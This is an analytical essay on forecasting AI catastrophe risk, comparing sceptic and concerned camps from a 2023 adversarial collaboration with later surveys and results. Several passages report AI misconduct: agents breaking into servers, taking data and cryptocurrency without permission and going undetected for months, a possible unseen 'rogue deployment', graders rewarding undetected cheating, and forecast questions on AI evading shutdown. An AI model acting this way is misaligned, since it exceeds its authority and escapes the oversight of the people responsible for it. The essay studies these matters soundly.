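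Learning the answer to an ideal crux would remove nearly all the distance between two people's forecasts. Suppose Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI set off explosive economic growth by 2030, and both would say less than 1% if it did not. They disagree only about the chance of that growth, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%. Learning whether it happened would remove 99.3% of the distance between their forecasts. A purely technical dispute about the next few years would look like this.

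### What the camps expected by 2030

The actual answers looked very different. The table gives the median forecasts each camp made in 2023 for some of the questions, followed by the median probability of catastrophe if the event occurred.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event: concerned | Chance of event: sceptics | Catastrophe if it happens: concerned | Catastrophe if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
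| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% | 25% | 0.12% |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem or one of a few others as famous | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI assembles a detailed model car from instructions | 20% | 5% | 25% | 0.20% |
| Computing power needed to match a leading result falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | 32% | 0.30% |
| AI writes better AI-writing software, unasked, and deploys it | 10% | 2% | 30% | 0.21% |
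| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1.0% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second larger than the first | 5% | 0.25% | 17% | 1.3% |

The two sides had similar expectations of how clever AI would soon be, though the sceptics expected slightly more from it in coding and mathematics than the concerned did. They differed over robots and sudden leaps in efficiency, and most of all over whether AI systems would escape human control or cause disasters.

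The last two columns show why these differences explain so little. Even if both camps saw the same event, their estimates of the risk would remain far apart. Their medians would be closest after two AI-caused disasters, but the concerned camp's would still be 13 times the sceptics'. After AI learned to write flawless code, it would be about 200 times as high.

### Blake and Yael

The question about replication and shutdown did more than any other to narrow disagreement. It asked whether METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find those three abilities by the end of 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues compared all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. In 49 of those pairs, either the ten-minute or the one-hour version of this question narrowed disagreement the most.

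In the median pair for the one-hour version, the sceptic (alias Blake) put the chance of a positive finding at 15% and the concerned participant (alias Yael) put it at 31.5%, which gives a compromise of 22.17%. The distances below use natural logarithms.

| Situation | Blake's estimate of catastrophe | Yael's estimate of catastrophe | Gap in percentage points | Distance on the log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
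| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 1.135 |
| Evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 1.603 |
| They do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.923 |
| Average, at the compromise probability | 0.20% | 21.9% | 21.66 | 1.074 |

Rosenberg and colleagues write that the question should cut the gap from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by 5.35%. Their printed forecasts give 21.66 points, a cut of only 4.6%. The percentages differ because they measure disagreement on the log scale, as their appendix on the two measures explains. On that scale the distance falls from 1.135 to 1.074, or by 5.3%, which matches their percentage apart from rounding. They seem to have then taken 5.35% off 22.7 to express the result in points, but a percentage change on one scale doesn't carry over to the other. The error is only about a fifth of a point, and on either scale about 95% of the disagreement remains.

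If evaluators found the abilities, Yael and Blake would end up further apart, because Yael's estimate would rise by almost eight points and Blake's by a fiftieth of a point. They would come closer only if the evaluators found nothing, because several more years of progress without these abilities would reassure Yael. Under the compromise probability, this outcome is the likelier one, so it has the most influence on the average. The camps' medians follow the same pattern. A negative finding would lower the concerned median from 25% to about 23% and leave the sceptics' median unchanged.

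A positive finding would reduce the disagreement more if we measured it as a ratio. The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, while the median concerned participant's would stay at 25%, so a 250-fold difference would become a 25-fold one. But the median sceptic gave a positive finding only a 1% chance, so it adds little to the expected change.

The 5% also depends on whose forecast of the evaluators' findings one uses. Yael's estimates in the two cases must average 22.9% when weighted by Yael's own probabilities, so the expected gap stays at 22.7 points on Yael's forecast. On Blake's forecast of 15%, it falls to about 20.9. In percentage points, all of the expected narrowing comes from their disagreement about how likely the finding is. Another pair, Flint and Riley, disagreed about this much more, with Flint giving the finding a 1% chance and Riley 55%. For them, the same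 question removes 23% of the distance.

This allows a small version of the belief swap that would separate technical from background explanations. If Blake and Yael swapped their forecasts of what evaluators will find and kept their other beliefs, Blake's risk estimate would rise from 0.200% to 0.204%, and Yael's would fall from 22.9% to 21.1%. Their estimates would still differ by a factor of about 100, because they mainly disagree about how dangerous the world would be whatever the evaluators find. Rosenberg and colleagues have begun developing a similar measure, which they call counterpart credences.

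### How far can we trust these answers?

Conditional forecasts are hard to make, and there is little evidence on whether anyone makes them well. More time for thought sometimes changed the answers substantially. When given ten minutes, the median concerned participant said that two escalating disasters caused by AI would raise the probability of catastrophe to 37%. In the hour-long version, the median was 17%, which was below their starting point, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The sceptics were no more consistent. When asked quickly, they gave a median probability of 15% that the US would adopt at least four of twelve proposed AI policies by 2030. On the longer question, their median was 50%, even though it required at least five of the same twelve policies.

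Participants also revised their overall estimates during the study. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the data and code behind the report, includes a warning that the same person's estimate can therefore differ from one crux to the next. Yael started from 22.9% on the evaluators question and 17.5% on the robots question. This 5.4-point difference is several times larger than the narrowing the best crux was expected to produce.

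People may also have pictured different events. A sceptic called James said that a positive finding by the evaluators might mean AI could only just do these things, and that it would probably prompt humans to strengthen their safeguards. Someone already afraid of AI may imagine a system holding out against a government. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought that one reading of the criteria would be much harder to satisfy than the rest, because it required work that would take a team of human engineers. AI also gains some of the relevant abilities before others. In an early test, UK AISI found that seven models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency but failed identity checks of the kind banks use. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) judges it plausible that agents used within AI companies could have set up a small "rogue deployment", in which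 agents run without any human knowing, and that they had a motive to do so. It isn't obvious whether that would count as a yes to the question from 2023.

Strict new laws might make AI safer, but their arrival might also mean that something alarming had happened. Most participants seem to have treated the events as signs rather than causes, so we can't infer from their answers whether they thought a law would help. People can also mispredict how they will revise their estimates. The concerned often expected new policies to have little effect on their estimates, but several lowered them that same spring because governments were paying attention.

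The cruxes may look weak partly because the organisers asked how people would react to each surprise separately, not to several together. We therefore can't add up the percentages or say how much of the gap a full set of answers would close. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* says that people also build their views from different basic concepts. One person may answer a whole series of questions from a single idea of institutional competence, while another judges each crisis separately. A list of separate events could then miss the one belief that matters, which might well be a background belief.

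Better questions may also exist. In a related experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, eight superforecasters judged questions drawn from interviews with experts. On average, these were nine times as informative about extinction from AI as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Even so, the participants in the collaboration did not find a decisive question, though they had strong reasons to find one and 250 ideas to choose from.

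### Four centuries apart

The camps agreed on one large technical question. Both thought AI would very probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%, which is evidence against the view that the sceptics consider AI a fad.

The two sides disagreed about what would follow. The organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the eleven sceptics said it would never happen.

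In follow-up interviews and written comments, sceptics explained how people could stay in charge for centuries even if AI became better than them at almost all mental work. Some important tasks would still need humans, much as the last problems with self-driving cars have been hard to solve. Machines might remain clumsy in the physical world, in line with Moravec's paradox, the observation that abstract reasoning is often easier for computers than the movement and perception that people manage without thinking. That would limit AI's power, because control over resources depends partly on physical action. Useful training data might run out, and people might decide not to use the systems or find them too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that someone would develop such AI by 2100 but that it would not be widely used, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

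The concerned answered that AI could act through people, by paying or blackmailing them, and through computer networks, so it would not need robots. They also expected human-level AI to speed up AI research, so that AI would quickly go from human level to far beyond it. Several thought that combining existing methods in new ways would be enough to get there. Gus, a sceptic, thought that moving beyond pattern matching would take conceptual breakthroughs.

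The economic forecasts were just as far apart. The organisers asked how likely it was that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, a rate with no precedent in the modern world economy. The concerned group's median answer was 43%, with a range from 15% to 75%. The sceptics' median was 2%, and their highest answer, 11.2%, was below the concerned group's lowest.

The two camps divide completely over how likely very fast economic growth is, but this explains little of their disagreement about risk. Ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no net effect. The concerned were split five to six. Some participants reasoned that an economy growing that fast must contain extremely powerful AI, and others that humans must have learned to control it. If we swap the camps' growth forecasts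 but keep each camp's median conditional risk estimates, the sceptics' overall estimate rises from 0.1% to about 0.27% and the concerned camp's ends up near 20%, which is still more than a seventyfold difference. These figures are rough because the medians come from different people.

### Disaster, but later and of another kind

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes. Besides extinction, these included AI halving the world's population or lowering average human well-being below 4 out of 10, whether through misuse, accident or an AI's own goals.

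| When at least one of these outcomes occurs | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(The sceptics' three periods add up to more than 30% because each figure is a separate median.)

On the broader question, the concerned group's median forecast for the period before 2100 was less than five times the sceptics', compared with 167 times on the narrow question about existential catastrophe at the end of the project. Over a thousand years, the two medians are nearly equal. The sceptics evidently also saw a danger from AI, but they expected it to come later and people to survive it. James said that a question about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century would have received a substantially different answer.

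We shouldn't read too much into the agreement over a thousand years, because nobody knows how to forecast the year 3000, and an answer of 30% or 40% may reflect little more than uncertainty. The camps' answers also overlapped less than the medians suggest: at least three-quarters of the concerned gave humanity a lower chance of escaping all these outcomes than the median sceptic did. The 7.6% is more informative, because it shows that sceptics take seriously the possibility of AI doing enormous harm within the lifetime of people alive today.

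The separate questions about extinction by 2100 show where the two sides differ most.

| Outcome by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned | Concerned figure divided by sceptics' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 0.02% | 12% | 600 |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally | 0.01% | 3% | 300 |
| Humans use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% | 17 |
| Misuse of AI causes a large fall in well-being | 4% | 2% | 0.5 |

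The sceptics were, if anything, more worried than the concerned group that people would use AI to make life miserable. They also thought extinction slightly more likely to come from human malice than from an AI's own aims, whereas the concerned group thought an AI's own aims 24 times as likely a cause as human malice. A general faith in human decency or in a robust world would lower all the sceptics' figures together, so it would not produce this pattern.

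### How much of the dispute is technical?

Differences in technical predictions that anyone can check by 2030 explain only a small part of the disagreement, as far as the study could measure. That counts against the simplest technical explanation, which is that the two sides agree on which facts would settle the question and only predict different results.

The two sides may still expect different things from the technology in the long run. Rosenberg and colleagues identify four long-run differences behind the gap: how soon AI will far exceed humans in every relevant field, how often AI systems will acquire goals that lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will remain hard, and how well society will respond. Three of these are mainly about what machines will be able and inclined to do. The extinction forecasts support this. If belief in human resilience explained the whole gap, it should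 lower the sceptics' estimates of extinction by misuse and of extinction by AI itself by about the same factor. The sceptics' estimates are lower by a factor of 17 for misuse and 600 for intentional extinction by AI, so a further factor of about 35 seems to come from beliefs about AI acting on its own. This is only a rough guide, because an independent superintelligence might overcome defences that would stop a human with AI tools, and because trust in people's ability to keep control of AI would also lower the sceptics' estimate of extinction by AI.

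Gus, a sceptic, put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and suspected that some other sceptics would find this high. Yet nobody in Gus's camp finished with an estimate of the overall risk above 2%. Most of the difference must come from doubt that such an AI will exist by 2100, or that it would succeed. Gus doubted that it would exist by then for a technical reason, the limits of current methods.

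Other sceptics expected delay for different reasons. Blake pointed out that people have often wrongly predicted that old technologies would disappear, and Ash noted that people take a long time to adopt new ones. These claims are about technology in general, so they count as background beliefs if we classify beliefs by the evidence people cite for them. A forecast like 2450 can therefore be technical in content and still depend heavily on a view of history. The concerned group's date of 2045 may have a similar origin, though the group's comments on timing are more about AI itself, such as falling costs and the automation of research.

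The study did not include the question that would separate these possibilities. The organisers asked how likely catastrophe would be if evaluators found certain abilities, or if growth exceeded 15%, but not how likely it would be if AI surpassed people in every field by 2045. A sceptic who answered 20% to that question would disagree with the concerned mainly about timing, while one who still answered 0.2% would disagree about the goals of such systems or about humanity's ability to withstand them.

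## Have events since 2022 moved either side?

Debate in 2022 and 2023 barely changed the gap between the camps, but outcomes that both sides had tried to predict have since become known. AI systems improved faster than nearly all forecasters expected, and in 2026 OpenAI disclosed several cases in which its agents did things nobody had authorised. If sceptics gave low estimates of AI risk mainly because they expected slow progress or had seen no dangerous behaviour, these events should have raised their estimates.

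### The first results from the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts in September 2025, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and these experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

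Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the outcomes that occurred. MATH is a set of competition math problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and QuALITY is a test of reading long passages.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
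|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

We can read each number in the last column as a likelihood ratio between the two groups' views of AI progress. The four results are not independent, because faster improvement in language models explains all of them. If we treat them as a single surprise, they favour the experts' view by roughly 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent. The experts predicted the next three years of AI progress poorly, but better than the other group did.

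Climate technology, by contrast, progressed more slowly than either group had forecast, and the superforecasters came closer because they had expected less change. Experts had forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters had forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters.

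The superforecasters expected slower change than the specialists in both fields, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate. This fits the background-beliefs hypothesis, which predicts that they would apply a general belief about the pace of change to every subject. However, two fields are weak evidence, and specialists may be too optimistic about technologies they work on.

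The scoring also shows how hard it is to learn much from short-run questions. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians did not clearly beat the trend rule.

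The Institute then compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so neither side can claim that better forecasters share its view of the risk. But many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, so this result doesn't show whether the people who best foresaw AI progress were more worried about it.

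### A panel that answers again

In June 2025 the Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly until 2028. At its launch the panel had more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. The experts included computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people working in the AI industry, some at the leading companies.

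The eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, repeated a question from the first. Panellists predicted AI's effect on society by 2040 using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The table shows the average level the same people expected each time, as given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

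| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Events seem to have brought experts and superforecasters closer on how much AI will matter. The gap between them fell by half in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17, because the superforecasters, who were more conservative, moved further. Their most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026. But about 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

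The panel also forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Superforecasters expected that by 2028 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037.

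In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, and experts gave 9%. We can't directly compare these answers with the newer panel's, because the judge, the deadline and many of the participants were different. But the superforecasters on the newer panel do not expect AI to develop more slowly than the experts do.

Expecting AGI sooner also did not make superforecasters more pessimistic. About 70% of them thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. This fits the 2023 collaboration, in which sceptics already agreed that AI would very probably surpass humans at most mental work by 2100.

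### Did estimates of catastrophe change?

The ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, is the closest match to the tournament's questions about catastrophe. Panellists estimated the chance that AI would cause the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, first assuming slow progress to 2030 and then rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it equals or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

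| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In 2022, AI experts gave a median of 12% for a catastrophe of this size by 2100. The 2026 question uses the same death toll and five-year window, but each of its figures assumes a particular speed of progress. If every expert considers rapid progress the most dangerous case and slow progress the least, the group's overall median must lie between 2% and 10%, below the 2022 figure. This doesn't show that experts have become calmer, because the 2022 group consisted of AI specialists who had applied to join a tournament about existential risk, whereas the 2026 panel includes many economists and policy researchers. The Institute's summary reports only the experts' medians for this question, so it gives no 2026 figure for the public or for superforecasters,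 whose 2022 figure was 2.13%.

In the survey, the experts' estimate for 2100 is five times as high in the rapid world as in the slow one. At the end of the 2023 collaboration, the concerned group's median estimate was 167 times the sceptics'. The collaboration asked about a different outcome, extinction or permanent collapse. But if speed affects the sceptics' estimates about as much as it affects these experts', a complete change of mind about speed would leave most of that gap in place.

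All three groups estimated the probability of a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The tournament had no matching question, so these figures can't show whether views have changed since 2022. They do show that superforecasters as a group don't expect AI to be harmless. Some forecasters explained their estimates for a larger catastrophe by saying that smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Their low estimates for the larger catastrophe therefore depend on how institutions respond to warnings, and faster AI progress alone would not refute them.

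### Almost everyone expected too little

The underestimates continued after the tournament. In late 2025 the panel's median expert predicted that AI would score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had solved three between them. The jump in ability was therefore smaller than it looks from the percentages, but it still came years earlier than the median expert predicted.

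In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd, who is also on the panel, compared a wider range of forecasts with 18 months of results. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He thinks a reader would have done well to take the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months.

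Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026. More than a thousand AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024, gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carried a $1 million reward. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to the one on the equations that describe fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

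Todd had a stake in the result because he had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to compare. But he also counts his own misses, including the 7% chance he gave to AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He explains his early errors by saying he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. A forecaster who strongly believed that unusual growth returns to normal would have made a larger error of the same kind.

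Todd and most of the other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on total output or employment by this point. This matters because "the world changes slowly" can refer to how fast AI improves or to how fast society changes in response. The results since 2022 count heavily against the expectation that AI would improve slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor, who treat AI as a normal technology, mainly defend the claim that society will change slowly, which benchmark scores cannot refute.

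In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics gave a mathematics breakthrough like this one by 2030 twice the probability that the concerned group did, so they were the better forecasters on this question. They also said that such a breakthrough would barely change their estimate of the risk. A sceptic who stands by that answer should therefore have about the same estimate as before, even after one of the most surprising achievements in AI.

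### The demonstrations that sceptics asked for

Sceptics had said that real dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory. In 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues asked about several such events, each defined by exact criteria. The table uses their short labels and gives each camp's median answers.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: catastrophe if no / if yes | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe if no / if yes |
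|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Evidence of misalignment" | 1% | 0.15% / 0.25% | 40% | 12% / 20% |
| "IC demonstration" (instrumental convergence) | 14% | 0.10% / 0.15% | 65% | 21% / 21% |
| "Power-seeking" | 5% | 0.10% / 0.22% | 15% | 21% / 18% |
| "Power-seeking shutdown" | 5% | 0.12% / 0.20% | 30% | 18% / 30% |

Any of these events would raise the median sceptic's estimate, but would at most roughly double it, leaving it far below the concerned group's. A few other events would have raised it at least tenfold, to 1% or slightly more, including the evaluators' finding on replication and shutdown, a pair of escalating disasters caused by AI, and AI heavily influencing the result of a democratic election. Rosenberg and colleagues note that a low starting point limits how far anyone can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever raising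 their estimate above 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

Both sides had a good deal of real AI behaviour to consider in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, OpenAI set up a page to disclose incidents of agents going rogue, and in September it began publishing reports under a new framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October the page listed 19 cases, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes agents that took government data without permission, spent someone else's cryptocurrency and gained access to internal systems. In some cases the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was ethical or permitted, but the model still went ahead. OpenAI often learned of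 the incidents only months later.

Researchers call this misalignment, meaning that a model ignores instructions or acts in ways its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. If the 19 cases met the criteria for "evidence of misalignment" in 2023, the sceptics gave a 1% chance to something the concerned group thought 40% likely, which would be a likelihood ratio of 40 in favour of the concerned group's view of how AI systems behave. But the sceptics probably had a much more demanding event in mind, since they gave it only a 1% chance. Even if the cases did qualify, the sceptics' own answers imply that they would raise their estimate of the risk only to 0.25%.

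People can also agree on what happened and disagree about what it means. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, suggested that earlier training had rewarded successful cheating because the automated graders did not detect it. Forlini reports that OpenAI has since improved its grading, extended its monitoring and cut models off from the live internet during training and testing. A sceptic may see an ordinary engineering fault that the company found and repaired, while someone already worried sees what theorists predicted, that training would produce behaviour nobody intended and nobody noticed until later.

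There is little direct evidence of whether sceptics changed their estimates. The two 2026 surveys provide none, because both ended before the July break-in and before OpenAI published its reports. Nobody appears to have published new estimates from the 2023 sceptics either. LeCun, at least, still did not fear extinction after the break-in.

The clearest public change of mind is about what AI can do. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, de Neufville (2026) judged in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they were close, partly because models that solve open mathematical problems can evidently produce insights of their own. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, so he may have had more reason than most to reconsider. His reversal still shows a skilled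 forecaster responding quickly to results, but it concerns the models' forecasting ability rather than the likelihood of catastrophe.

### What a failed forecast does to a prior

Sceptics who expected slow progress were wrong about that. How much this should change their estimate of the risk depends on why the estimate was low. Suppose Nora and Paul both put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%. Nora thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will bring abrupt change, but that people would probably survive it. Paul agrees with the concerned camp that abrupt change would be extremely dangerous, and his estimate is low only because he is almost certain that change will be slow. Both then see several years of AI progress that they consider ten times as likely if change will be abrupt as if it will be slow.

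| | Nora | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of abrupt change, before | 10% | 0.4% |
| Catastrophe if change is abrupt | 0.35% | 20% |
| Catastrophe if change is slow | 0.07% | 0.02% |
| Overall estimate, before | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Chance of abrupt change, after | 53% | 3.9% |
| Overall estimate, after | 0.22% | 0.79% |

Nora thinks abrupt change is five times as dangerous as slow change, the same ratio the panel's experts gave for rapid and slow AI progress. She now thinks abrupt change is more likely than not, but her estimate of the risk has only doubled. Paul's estimate has risen almost eightfold, though he still expects slow change. Sceptics who had looked identical can therefore respond differently to events since 2022.

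The answers from 2023 suggest that the median sceptic was more like Nora. Such a person could stop believing that AI improves slowly and still doubt that AI systems would try to kill everyone, that they could succeed, or that people would fail to stop them. If so, the camps did differ over how fast AI would improve, but this did not explain most of the gap between them. The evidence about the role of the belief that society changes slowly is weaker, because a sceptic may accept every benchmark result and still expect institutions to have decades to adapt.

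The same reasoning limits what the concerned camp can claim. Being right about the speed of AI progress makes their forecasts of AI abilities more credible, but those forecasts don't cover whether highly capable AI would cause human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* leaves open how far anyone should trust a camp's estimate for 2100 if it proves right about 2030. That depends on whether the same belief produced both forecasts. For Paul it did, so if his 2030 forecast fails, he should be less confident in his forecast for 2100. Nora's two forecasts are largely separate, and only evidence about what powerful AI does, or how people respond to it, would change her 2100 forecast much.

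## Which parts of history does each side reason from?

People need a prior before they can update on evidence, and both camps in the 2023 adversarial collaboration took theirs partly from history. Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that the sceptics and the concerned disagreed about which past events AI resembles and which kinds of evidence to trust. Remarks from the forum, the video calls and the closing survey supported this. But the researchers did not measure these beliefs separately or ask about subjects other than AI, so the remarks show how people defended their estimates, which may not be how they arrived at them.

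### Old technologies, false alarms and extinct mammals

The sceptics reasoned mostly from the history of technology. Blake thought that forecasters who predict the end of an old technology underestimate how useful people find it and how attached they are to it. Ash's rule of thumb was that any substantially new technology that will be widely available in 2030 should already have had a consumer market in 2023. Virtual reality might pass that test, but Ash thought humanoid robots would fail it.

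Blake also compared scenarios of AI catastrophe to Y2K, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because many of them stored the year as two digits. Very little went wrong that day, but programmers had spent years repairing the fault, so Y2K can also serve as an example of a real danger that people dealt with in time. Anyone who uses it as a precedent needs a view about why so little went wrong.

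The concerned group reasoned from what happened to other species. Large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, and the group feared that people would be in a similar position once AI became much more capable than humans. This comparison also depends on historical details, so a fact about the past can change someone's view of the risk without any news about AI. One concerned participant lowered an estimate after reconsidering how often other species died out.

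Both camps accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would end a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned camp thought it was the claim that humans would go on living safely alongside something smarter than themselves.

Participants also mentioned the Industrial Revolution, the usual example of a real break in history. *AI 2027* forecasts that superhuman AI will have an even greater impact within a decade. But the same episode can support a belief in slow change. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam power raised productivity noticeably only after 1830, though James Watt had patented his steam engine in 1769, because the industries that first used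 it were a small part of the economy. However, the IMF also reports that computers and communications technology brought larger and faster gains than early steam did, and someone who extends that pattern would expect AI to be faster still.

### How the reference class sets the prior

A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns a count of past cases into a probability. If an event happened in s out of n cases, the rule gives

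probability = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose one person lists 1,000 past technologies, none of which ended humanity. The rule gives 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. Another person lists 100 species of large mammal that encountered humans for the first time, 25 of which died out. The rule gives 26/102, or about 25%. These counts are imaginary and were chosen to match the camps' starting medians, but neither person needed to know anything about AI except which list it belongs on.

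Freitas Groff (2023) attempted this exercise in *AI Reference Classes*. Different ways of interpreting and combining reference classes gave priors for human extinction from AGI by 2070 that ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The highest is more than 1,600 times the lowest, whereas the two camps' medians differed by a factor of 250 at the start of the collaboration. The averages varied less, from about 0.03% to 4%, but still by a factor of more than 100. The choice of class matters much less for the prior that AGI will gain control of the resources that humans now control, which ranged only from 5% to 60%.

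One response is to use several classes at once. Wesley, a concerned participant, said that because different classes suggest different priors, nobody should start extremely confident. With the imaginary lists, for example, a forecaster who gives 90% of the weight to the technologies and 10% to the mammals gets a prior of about 2.6%, roughly 26 times the sceptics' median. To stay near 0.1%, a sceptic has to give the mammals almost no weight. A sceptic could answer that such an average mostly reflects the most alarming class in it, so anyone can raise it by adding a frightening comparison.

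No rule determines which class is correct, which philosophers call the reference class problem. AI is software, a general-purpose technology, a subject of expert warnings and perhaps a new kind of agent. A narrower class contains cases that are more like AI, but fewer of them, and the class of machines far more capable than people is empty. Choosing the most similar cases doesn't solve the problem, because one has to know which similarities matter. The extinct mammals are a good comparison if AI systems will pursue their own goals in competition with people, but electric motors are a better one if AI remains a tool that people buy, operate and switch off. Choosing between them requires a view of what AI will be like, so a disagreement about history can be partly a technical one.

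Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that forecasters have neither a useful reference class for AI risk nor a precise model of it, so their numbers are only personal judgments. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* partly defends such numbers, because when people state their beliefs about AI as probabilities, others can keep track of who predicts its progress well. Such track records help with forecasts about the next few years, but much less with forecasts of extinction by 2100.

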